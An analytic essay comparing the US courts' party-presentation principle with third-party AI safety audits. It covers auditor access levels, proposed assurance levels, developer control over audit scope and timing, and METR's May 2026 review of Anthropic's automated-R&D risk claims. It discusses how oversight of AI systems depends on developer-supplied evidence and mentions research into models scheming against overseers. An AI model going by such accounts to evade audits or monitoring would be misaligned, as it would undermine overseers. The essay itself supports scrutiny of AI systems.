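# Party Presentation in Court and Developer-Supplied Evidence in AI Safety Audits

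## How courts depend on parties and auditors depend on developers

Under the principle of party presentation, United States courts decide the issues the parties raise and do not introduce their own. The principle belongs to the adversarial system, in which opposing parties gather evidence and argue the case before a neutral judge. In the main alternative, the inquisitorial system, the judge directs the investigation. In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside auditor assesses an AI company's systems or its claims about their safety. The auditor gets most of its material from the company that built the system (the developer). Judges and auditors must therefore both reach conclusions from material selected by someone with a stake in the outcome. But a judge normally hears from two parties who want opposite outcomes, while an auditor hears from only one interested party, the developer.

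### One dispute, two procedures

Suppose a bakery buys an industrial oven, the oven overheats and ruins the kitchen, and the bakery sues the manufacturer in an American court. The bakery's lawyer files a complaint stating what happened, which legal duty the manufacturer broke and what the bakery wants, say $200,000 for breach of warranty. The manufacturer's lawyer files an answer that denies some of this and adds any defences, such as the bakery's neglect of maintenance. Those two documents determine most of what the case will be about. During discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, which is how the bakery's lawyer finds an engineer's email about a faulty thermostat. At trial, each lawyer calls witnesses and cross-examines the other side's. The judge rules on what the jury may hear and explains the law, the jury returns a verdict, and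 the judge enters judgment.

In the same example, the bakery might have sued a month after the legal deadline, and a repairer who inspected the oven the week before the fire might live across the street. If the manufacturer's lawyer overlooks the deadline, the judge ordinarily won't raise it, and the bakery may win a case it should have lost. If neither lawyer calls the repairer, the jury will usually decide without that testimony.

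An investigating judge would instead open a file on the fire, send for the maintenance records, appoint an expert on ovens and ask who else had been in the kitchen, and so learn about the repairer. The lawyers could propose lines of inquiry and dispute the results, but the judge would run the investigation. Real courts mix the two models. Investigating judges in the full sense belong to criminal procedure, in France, Spain and some other countries. In civil suits in continental Europe, the parties still define the claim, though the judge commonly takes a larger part in questioning witnesses and choosing experts.

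### Issues are one thing, proof another

Strictly, party presentation covers identifying the issues in a case but not supplying the evidence. The law firm Robins Kaplan (2016) groups the two together when it writes that American procedure assumes litigants will "identify their disputes and present evidence and argument". The Supreme Court restated the principle in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), repeating an older formula that courts "rely on the parties to frame the issues for decision" (quoted in a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris). How far the ruling reaches is open to argument. *The Sineneng-Smith Doctrine* (Pohlman, 2022) sets out four readings, from a strong one about new legal theories to one confined to overbreadth, the doctrine that courts may strike down a law because it forbids too much protected speech. All four readings concern questions of law, not witnesses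 or documents.

In adversarial procedure, the parties' control over proof is related to their control over the issues, but less strict. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* lists it as a separate typical feature, alongside a relatively passive tribunal. The Federal Rules of Evidence let a judge call a witness or appoint an expert without a request from either side, so the judge in the oven case could have called the repairer, although American judges seldom use these powers. In French civil procedure, a judge may also order inquiries into the facts without a request, but may not raise the missed deadline if the manufacturer doesn't.

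An audit can likewise have a broad question and little evidence, or a narrow question and more evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit auditor, assessed a risk report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its systems are. The reviewers had no other evidence to consult if the report raised doubts. Staff from Transluce, another nonprofit, will see much more because they will work on site at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment only of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. More documents would have helped the METR reviewers but would not widen Transluce's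 question.

### What an audit is, and what the developer hands over

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They note that auditing of this kind did not yet exist when they wrote. Using "auditor" more loosely, for any outside body that assesses a developer's systems or claims, fits the field better, since many of these bodies prefer to call themselves evaluators or assessors.

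There are few AI safety auditors. Besides METR and Transluce, the private ones include Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their overseers, SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and Irregular, a security firm. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models before release. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). METR lists 15 evaluation reports there, going back to March 2023, and 12 came out of partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. An auditor who wants more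 access to a closed model than customers get has to ask the developer for it.

What the auditor gets by asking varies enormously, and Brundage and colleagues sort the technical part by depth:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs, usually through an API, an interface by which one program calls another.
- **Gray-box access** adds a partial view of the workings, such as the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) or the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words.
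- **White-box access** opens up the weights, the architecture and all the intermediate values the model computes.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the surroundings: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions of the model that do not refuse requests.

The helpful-only versions matter because a tester can learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the dangerous thing. Developers can also supply evidence about themselves as organisations, including board minutes, incident reports, staff interviews and signed statements by management.

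For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* came from an earlier, more modest engagement. Its evidence included a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. All of this is developer-supplied evidence, which METR had only because a developer chose to provide it.

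Auditors also depend on developers for plain model access, although it feels more like independent testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an evaluation. An auditor can therefore test the wrong thing even when both sides act in good faith. Developers also control when testing happens. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations on early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), however, reports that until recently outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Both accounts can be true, since a checkpoint may predate the launch by very little, and Brundage and colleagues found that early access rarely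 began more than a few weeks before launch.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion while taking very different amounts on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference. A higher level means that the audit gives more confidence and relies less on the developer's word. The levels rate the audit, not the developer, so an audit at a high level could establish that a company's safeguards are very poor. The proposal has an interest behind it. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, published it alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that, as Fortune (2026) reported, calls for independent audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

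An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor tests several versions through an API, reads chains of thought, can switch off certain safety filters, and receives a limited set of internal documents. On most other matters, such as how the company trained the model, the auditor largely accepts the company's written statements without checking them. The audit can expose dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but it cannot reveal undisclosed training runs, deliberate concealment, or differences between the documents and what staff do.

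Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", though in other industries it might not qualify as an audit. In January 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. The deepest pilots they knew of consisted of API testing, access to helpful-only models and some chains of thought, limited documentation, private assurances on specific claims and one staff interview. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

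An audit at **AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months at least and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads logs and records of decisions, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model under test is the one customers get. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas resemble the rest and that the developer is not actively deceiving them, so the audit would miss a well-hidden second system.

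**AAL-3, high assurance,** drops most of that second assumption. The audit runs for years, and the auditors have white-box access to every model, monitor continuously, and can examine any system, process or decision. This level still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. **AAL-4, very high assurance,** is for situations in which the auditor must expect cheating at every opportunity, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. It calls for tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. The only remaining risks should then be evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

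Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Both levels depend on compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undeclared training run. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging. One promising set-up for examining a model without exposing its secrets had run only on small systems outside production. The upper levels also require accredited auditors and a body that inspects the audits, and neither was in place. Cost looks like the lesser obstacle. The researchers estimated, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year, which is not much for a frontier company. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027, given heavy investment.

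In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members get company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In November, METR used a private version of an Anthropic risk report and extensive other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

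By the January criteria, that work exceeds AAL-1 and partly meets AAL-2. METR also meets one condition of AAL-3, that the auditor be paid by someone other than the company under audit. But it has not done the years of continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires, and access like an employee's falls short of authority to examine everything. The level also describes METR's own confidence. Readers have less basis for that confidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

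OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, as its four auditors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it gives less access than Altman promised. The pilot's terms support this assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months under "scoped rules of access", which is long enough for AAL-2 but limits where they may look. Transluce's six weeks are closer to the length of an AAL-1 audit. AAL-1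 is therefore no longer the highest level reached in practice, but no audit has reached AAL-3.

### Court and audit at six points

| Point of comparison | US court | AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The parties, through complaint and answer | Auditor and developer, by agreement on scope |
| Supply of facts | Both parties, each with an interest in what the other leaves out | Mostly the developer |
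| Opposition | An opponent who cross-examines and calls rival witnesses | Usually none; the auditor must supply the doubt as well as the verdict |
| Compulsion | Court orders, with penalties for disobedience | Mostly requests, under a contract the developer has agreed to |
| Independent checking | Allowed but rare: a judge may call a witness or appoint an expert | Routine where access permits: auditors run their own tests |
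| Publication | Judgments and most filings are public | The contract decides, and developers can often redact |

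## The party-presentation principle in US law

For most of their history, federal appeals courts, which review trial court decisions, chose when to take up a point that neither side had argued. The Supreme Court praised restraint but let them choose. But in a 2008 case about a prison sentence, and in at least three cases since 2020, it overturned appeals court decisions for going further than any party had asked.

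### Greenlaw, Sineneng-Smith and Clark

Michael Greenlaw, a member of a gang that controlled the crack trade in part of south Minneapolis, was convicted on seven counts. Two were for carrying a gun in connection with crimes, and the second of those required at least 25 years in prison. The trial judge misread the law and, over the government's objection, imposed 10 years for it, for a total of 442 months. Greenlaw appealed, arguing for 15 years in all. The government did not appeal. Its lawyers mentioned the judge's mistake only to rebut the claim that the sentence was too long, and they asked the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to leave the sentence unchanged. The Eighth Circuit rejected Greenlaw's arguments, then corrected the mistake on its own initiative, adding 15 years.

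When the case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Greenlaw that the appeals court had erred, so the justices invited an outside lawyer to defend the longer sentence. Ginsburg (2008) rejected that lawyer's argument in the majority opinion in *Greenlaw v. United States*. She relied on the cross-appeal rule, under which an appeals court may not change a judgment to benefit a party that has not appealed, and treated that rule as an application of party presentation. The Court had already applied the rule in 1865, when it let litigants keep an award to which they plainly had no right because their opponent had not appealed. It also helped Greenlaw that Congress had reserved the decision to pursue a sentencing appeal for a few senior Justice Department officials, because judges who corrected a sentencing error unasked would be overriding those officials.

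Justice Alito dissented. He accepted the rule for the vast majority of cases but wanted appeals courts to be free to break it to correct a grave error, because the public has an interest in correcting mistakes that undermine confidence in the law. Justice Breyer agreed that appeals courts have this freedom but thought the Eighth Circuit had misused it. He saw no great injustice in releasing Greenlaw at about age 62 rather than 77.

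The Eighth Circuit had acted on an error in the record that the government had pointed out, but in the next case the Ninth Circuit introduced a theory of its own. Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in San Jose. She charged each client $6,800 to apply for a route to legal residence, knowing that they had all missed the deadline, and took in more than $3.3 million. The government prosecuted her under a law against encouraging non-citizens to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. Her lawyers argued that the law did not cover filing applications, that it was too vague, and that the First Amendment protected her own conduct.

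After hearing those arguments, the Ninth Circuit judges named three outside organisations and invited them to brief three questions the judges had written. One was whether the law was overbroad because of its effect on other people's speech. The parties' lawyers could choose whether to respond to the briefs. At the second hearing, the organisations got 20 minutes and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer got 10. The judges then struck down the provision as overbroad, reasoning that it might reach even a grandmother who begs her grandchild to stay.

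Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had by then adopted the overbreadth argument, as almost any lawyer would after such a hint from the bench. The Supreme Court, in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), still unanimously called the ruling an abuse of discretion and sent the case back for a decision on the parties' own arguments. The government won the second time, Pohlman notes. The Ninth Circuit's overbreadth theory got a full hearing three years later in another case, *United States v. Hansen*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That Statutory Criminalization of Encouraging or Inducing Illegal Immigration* (2023) reports that the Court found the law not overbroad.

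The Supreme Court then applied the principle to a Maryland murder conviction in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). According to the state's witnesses, Jeremiah Sweeney was arguing with neighbours about stolen marijuana when he opened fire and killed a bystander about 75 yards away. The central question at trial was whether the fatal shot could have come from where Sweeney stood. One juror visited the scene and told the others about it. The lawyers and the judge agreed to dismiss that juror and continue with the other eleven. Nobody questioned the remaining jurors about what they had heard, and they convicted Sweeney.

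Through a court-appointed lawyer, Sweeney later asked the federal courts to review his conviction. His only claim was that his trial lawyer should have asked to question the remaining jurors. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on a different ground. It held that the combined failures of the juror, judge and trial lawyer had deprived Sweeney of his rights to an impartial jury and to confront the witnesses against him. Maryland had never had a chance to answer that theory. The Supreme Court reversed without full briefing or argument and told the Fourth Circuit to rule on the claim Sweeney had made.

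### Margolin and the question nobody asked

In all three of these cases, the appeals judges already had the facts they wanted, but in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*, the judges wanted facts they didn't have. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, requires its judges to get a supervisor's approval before giving public speeches about their work. The judges' association challenged this policy in a federal trial court as a violation of the First and Fifth Amendments.

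The association first had to show that the trial court could hear its case. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, as the Supreme Court has read it, federal employees must take most workplace complaints to a review body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, and to an official called the Special Counsel, rather than start in a trial court. The association accepted this reading and argued only that its constitutional claims fell outside the Act. The trial court disagreed and dismissed the case in 2023.

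The Fourth Circuit also held that the Act covered the claims, which, given the parties' arguments, should have ended the appeal. By 2025, however, the President had removed the Special Counsel and two Board members, the Board had lacked a quorum, and the government was challenging the constitutionality of such officials' protections against removal. The judges reasoned that if the Board no longer worked as Congress had intended, Congress might not have wanted to send employees there. They sent the case back to the trial court and told it to find out how the system was functioning.

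The Supreme Court reversed on 26 May 2026 in an unsigned opinion, printed in its *Order List* (2026) for that day. The parties had argued about whether the Act covered these particular claims, but the Fourth Circuit had asked whether the Act still sent any claims to the Board at all, without hearing from either side on that question. The justices considered this sufficient grounds for reversal.

The ruling shows that party presentation can leave an important question unexamined when neither party raises it. The condition of the Board mattered to every federal employee with a complaint covered by the Act, but only the two parties to the case could raise it. The association had conceded the general point in the trial court, before the removals, when there was little reason to contest it. The government had carried out the removals and had no reason to invite an inquiry into their effects. The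 appeals judges could see a possible problem in the public record, but the rule barred them from ordering anyone to look into it.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, thought the inquiry would have been pointless anyway, because only Congress can change a statute, whatever a President does to the officials who apply it. But the Court's opinion does not depend on that view, and its reasoning would apply equally to facts that could have decided the case. This case produced no findings on the question, though another employee can still raise it in another lawsuit.

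The justices criticised the Fourth Circuit for not asking the parties for briefs before it ruled, but they did not write that briefs would have made the ruling acceptable. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the parties had a chance to respond, and the Supreme Court still vacated the appeals court's ruling.

### Whom the reasons protect

Judges defend the party-presentation principle on the grounds that it keeps the court neutral, gives the parties notice of the issues, and respects their right to run their own case, which they know better than the judge does. These reasons are stronger when the outcome affects only the parties than when it also affects people outside the case.

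The neutrality argument for party presentation is that a judge who builds an argument for one side is working for that side, and will probably do so more often for the side the judge already prefers. This concern still applies when outsiders are at risk, since a judge who looks for harm to the public may come to want to find it. But a passive judge is neutral only between the parties. If both prefer not to raise an issue, a judge who goes along with them favors them over everyone else the issue affects.

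A lack of notice is simpler to remedy. Ginsburg argued that Greenlaw might have planned his appeal differently had he known it could add 15 years to his sentence. Alito replied that a court can warn the parties and ask for further briefs, and that the majority's rule gave defendants notice only a few weeks sooner, in a very small number of cases. Alito seems right about the parties. Fairness to them is a reason to consult them before deciding a new question, but little reason to avoid deciding it. Consulting the parties doesn't help outsiders, who usually receive no notice either way.

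Autonomy is the weakest of the four justifications where outsiders are concerned. In *Greenlaw*, Ginsburg quoted Justice Scalia's premise that "the parties know what is best for them", and Greenlaw was best placed to judge whether an appeal was worth the risk. The premise fits Sineneng-Smith's case less well, because overbreadth is an argument about other people's speech, and her lawyers had no duty to those people. A defendant may drop her own defence, but it's harder to see why she should be able to drop one that protects someone else, such as the grandmother. The usual answer is that a later defendant can still raise the argument, as Hansen did, but this assumes there will be a later case. When a developer and auditor have agreed on the scope of an audit, people whom the AI model might harm have no such second chance within that audit.

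Ginsburg quoted an appeals judge, Richard Arnold, who observed that lawyers almost always know far more about their cases than judges do. This is plainly true of facts, but that knowledge helps outsiders only if whoever has it also has a reason to share it. In *Margolin*, the government was the party best placed to describe the state of the Board.

*Greenlaw* is the easiest of the four cases to defend because the public had both an interest in the correct sentence and a representative. Congress had chosen officials to decide, on the public's behalf, whether to seek more prison time, and they had decided against it. In *Margolin*, by contrast, no party had the job of representing other federal employees.

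### Where judges may act unasked

The Court calls the principle "supple, not ironclad", and it has substantial exceptions. The firmest exception is jurisdiction, a court's legal power to hear a case. Federal courts must check it themselves at every stage, and the parties cannot create it by agreeing that it exists. Pohlman lists related matters that judges may raise, including standing (whether the person suing has suffered the right kind of injury) and collusive suits, where the two sides only pretend to disagree.

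*Margolin* fits awkwardly with this exception. The trial court's power to hear the association's claims was itself a question of jurisdiction, but the justices did not discuss the duty to check jurisdiction. The most likely explanation is that the duty exists to keep courts within their powers, whereas the Fourth Circuit was looking for facts that might have given the trial court more power over covered claims than either party thought it had.

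Judges also help people who have no lawyer, and may treat a prisoner's mislabelled motion as the kind it should have been. Ginsburg explained most departures from the principle in criminal cases this way. The exception follows from the principle's own logic, because the argument that parties know their own cases best assumes they have competent lawyers. Represented parties sometimes get help too. In *Day v. McDonough* (2006), the Court allowed a judge to correct a state's obvious miscalculation of a filing deadline, provided the state had not knowingly waived the deadline. The oven manufacturer whose lawyer forgets the deadline should not count on the same help, since *Day* concerned a prisoner's challenge to a conviction.

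The plain-error rule lets appeals courts in criminal cases correct an obvious mistake that affects important rights, even if nobody objected at the time. The Eighth Circuit relied on this rule to lengthen Greenlaw's sentence. Ginsburg answered that the Supreme Court had used it only in favour of defendants who had sought review. Some lower courts will also take up an unargued point to avoid a miscarriage of justice, or because it raises a significant question of great public concern. The public-concern ground comes closest to an exception for outsiders, but Pohlman attributes it to only a few courts.

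Another exception lets courts determine for themselves what the law is. In *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991), the Court held that once an issue is properly before a court, the judges may work out the correct legal rule without being limited to the parties' theories. Without this power, two lawyers who made the same mistake could force a court to repeat it. Judges constantly use the power in small ways, such as consulting a dictionary or a precedent that neither side cited. The Sixth Circuit once asked the parties to analyse a constitutional phrase using a large database of historical texts, a method neither had proposed, and then decided that the method did not help much.

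The Court extended this power considerably in 1993, when it approved the D.C. Circuit's decision to ask whether a banking statute was still in force, although neither side had questioned it. That case seems very similar to *Margolin*, where the judges also doubted something about a statute that both sides took for granted. But the D.C. Circuit had given the parties ample opportunity to brief the question and could find the answer in the statute books, whereas the Fourth Circuit consulted neither side and wanted evidence about current events. The justices did not mention the 1993 case in *Margolin*, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

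Courts often ask for further briefs, but the Supreme Court has said that lower courts need not always do so before deciding on a new ground. Chin's *Lawyers should lawyer, judges should judge* suggests that a tactful court could get around much of *Sineneng-Smith*. If the Ninth Circuit judges had raised overbreadth in their questions at the hearing, Sineneng-Smith's lawyer could have asked to file a brief on it, and the issue would have come before the court at a party's request. If Chin is right, the decision restrains judges who raise new issues clumsily more than judges who are determined to reach them. However, this approach works only when a lawyer takes the hint, and it would have been of little use if both sides preferred not to raise the issue.

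### The critics and the Court's own practice

Frost (2009), in *The Limits of Advocacy*, makes the best-known case for letting judges raise new issues. When the parties omit a relevant legal argument, by mistake or on purpose, the court may state the law inaccurately or incompletely, and that statement will affect later litigants. Frost therefore argues that judges should supply the missing argument themselves, as long as they do not advocate for one side and they give the parties a chance to respond. Frost adds that this can make a ruling narrower when both parties have relied on a broad proposition that the case does not require.

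Frost's opponents hold that courts exist to settle disputes, so the parties should decide what those disputes are about. They can also point to *Hansen*, where the theory the Ninth Circuit supplied unasked was wrong, though a single case proves little. Frost's own conditions would rule out what the Fourth Circuit did in *Clark* and *Margolin*, since it consulted nobody. Her argument is also about law, so it gives judges a reason to get a statute right but much less reason to send a trial court looking for facts.

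Pohlman criticizes the enforceable version of the principle as new. He found that neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had thrown out a ruling for violating the principle before *Sineneng-Smith*. (*Greenlaw* rested on the cross-appeal rule.) State and federal courts cited *Sineneng-Smith* in 134 cases within a year, even though Ginsburg had named no law that gave the Court power to enforce the principle. Pohlman considers several possible sources of that power and rejects most of them. He rejects the constitutional guarantee of due process, for example, because the Ninth Circuit had told the parties about the new issue and let them respond.

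In 2022, Pohlman distinguished four readings of *Sineneng-Smith* and expected courts to settle on a narrow one, limited to constitutional questions or perhaps to overbreadth alone. *Clark* did not involve overbreadth, and the new question in *Margolin* was mainly about what Congress intended in a statute. The broader reading, under which judges may not inject any new legal issue without a good reason, now fits the decisions better.

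In *Party presentation*, published after *Clark*, Little objects that the Court cited no constitutional provision or statute when it turned a sensible presumption into a rule that decides cases. One of the two precedents it cited was about limits on prisoners' lawsuits, and its only relevant passage was a passing baseball joke about judges calling balls and strikes. Little also doubts that passive judges produce fair results when one side has the better lawyer. For example, a prisoner may stay in prison because their lawyer overlooked a strong claim.

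Little concedes that the Fourth Circuit should have let Maryland respond, and reports that Jeff Anderson, a law professor, endorses the principle but accepts that it must sometimes give way. The word "supple" in *Sineneng-Smith* also suggests that the principle allows exceptions. Little hoped that the justices would soon explain themselves, probably not unanimously. *Margolin* followed five months later, with no recorded dissent, and gave no constitutional or statutory source for the rule.

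Another criticism is that the Supreme Court doesn't follow the principle itself. Dorf on Law (2020) pointed out that ten days before *Sineneng-Smith*, the justices had asked for briefs on a new question in the litigation over Donald Trump's financial records. *Sineneng-Smith* may itself be an example, because the unanimous Court faulted the Ninth Circuit for deciding the case on grounds the parties had not pressed, although neither party had pressed that objection. Chin notes that the government had mentioned the Ninth Circuit's unusual procedure without asking the justices to reverse because of it, and that the lawyers spent the whole hearing on the statute.

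The Harvard Law Review's *Perttu v. Richards* gives older examples. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Court barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, although Mapp's lawyer had expressly declined to ask it to overrule the contrary precedent. The request to overrule appeared in a three-sentence paragraph of an outside brief. The justices split five to four in the *Perttu* case itself in 2025, and Barrett accused the majority of deciding a prisoner's case on a statutory theory that neither party had presented. In December 2025, a month after *Clark*, the Court considered whether the President could deploy the National Guard in Chicago. It asked for briefs on the meaning of "regular forces", a phrase the parties had not disputed, and ruled against the government based on its reading of that phrase. Morrison & Foerster's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* recounts that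 Alito, in a dissent joined by Thomas, cited *Clark* against the majority.

Ginsburg had anticipated the charge and attached to *Sineneng-Smith* a list of the Court's own requests for briefs and appointments of outside lawyers from 2015 to 2020. She maintained that none resembled the Ninth Circuit's takeover. Most of the requests for briefs do look milder, because the Court was checking whether it should hear a case at all, looking for a narrower way to decide it, or clarifying something the parties had argued. But in the list she also acknowledged "rare instances" in which the justices asked about a constitutional issue that nobody had directly presented.

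The *Harvard Law Review* essay offers a better defence, which is that the Supreme Court has more reason to depart from the parties' arguments because its rulings bind the whole country, while an appeals court can issue an unpublished opinion that affects only the litigants. This reason is respectable, but it is close to Frost's view that judges should look beyond the parties when other people will have to live under the result. It also applies, on a smaller scale, to appeals courts, whose published opinions bind every federal trial court in their region. The argument does little to justify the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Clark*, which was unpublished. But the court's opinion in *Margolin* was published, and the question it raised concerned federal employees well beyond the association's members.

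## Who chooses the questions an AI audit answers

No rule like party presentation stops an AI auditor from raising an issue that the developer left out. The limits on an auditor come mostly from what the two sides agree to before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work.

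### How the scope gets set

An audit's scope depends on five choices: which risks, which models, as of what date, which of the developer's claims, and how good the evidence must be. Anthropic and METR each made some of these choices for the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026.

Anthropic chose the risks that its reports cover. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) uses the four categories of catastrophe in the company's own safety policy: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with creating new ones, sabotage by the models themselves, and automated research and development (R&D). Brundage and colleagues propose a wider list for audits, which adds the theft of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Anthropic explains that it picked a small number of especially salient risks and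 deals with others elsewhere. Its August report has three categories, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes are not exhaustive. Neither report has a category for criminals who use the models to hack, although Brundage and colleagues give cyberattacks as their example of misuse. METR narrowed the range further by covering only the R&D section in its May review.

Anthropic also chose the models. Its conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and anything weaker. The conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report also covered some future models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The timing depended on Anthropic's timetable and the length of the review. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a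 newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. The same thing had happened in November, when METR published a verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

A review this slow cannot help anyone decide whether to release a model, but it may have other uses. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

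METR had more freedom in choosing the claims. It picked five that it considered central to the argument, though Anthropic had not singled them out. It also wrote its own grading scale. For each claim, METR graded the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence separately, then recorded whether it agreed. METR called a flaw "critical" only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

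The developer, however, sets the danger thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the company's policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic had also set the early warning threshold in METR's November review and could change it.

### Reviewing an argument or framing a question

In a review, the developer writes an argument and the auditor criticises it. In an assessment, the auditor frames the question and decides what evidence would answer it, as METR did when it studied AI agents inside four companies for its Frontier Risk Report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, makes a similar distinction in a report on third-party assessments. It uses "confirmation" for checking a developer's own work and "robustness" for testing a model with methods the assessor chooses.

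The Forum says an auditor can confirm a developer's work by rerunning the tests, examining whether they measure what they should, or tracing the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. It acknowledges that an auditor who only studies the design of a test will miss bugs that appear when the test runs, and that one who only reads a safety argument learns how the safeguards should work but little about how they perform under stress.

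Reviewers can also easily miss a danger that the developer never mentioned. Someone who works through an argument claim by claim is well placed to spot a bad inference, but the danger can exist even if every claim is true.

An auditor who frames the question can look for that danger directly but may never discover that the developer's tests are faulty, and the developer will then keep using them. Auditors also know a system less well than its developers do, and they tend to ask questions they have the skills to answer. METR says it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

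In the Forum's account, developers decide which kind of assessment to commission and when. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near or past one might also need independent methods. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but the developer usually uses its own tests to judge how close a model is to the threshold. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer will also underestimate the need for independent testing.

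### METR's review of May 2026

In the R&D section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not close to being able to. The company said AI research could serve as an early proxy for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

Most of the company's tests could no longer support the first step. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with better tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none believed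 it met the threshold.

METR obtained the questions and found that they could not support such a confident conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, and a 45% chance is not very low. METR proposed adding an option below 1%. It also thought the wording might encourage low answers, since the key table had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

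METR learned about the missing answer through correspondence with Anthropic. Five of the 16 people had at first chosen a higher option. Anthropic followed up with those five and wrote that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But the company also told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question as defined. Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering something else, and counted the reply as a no. In METR's corrected version, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

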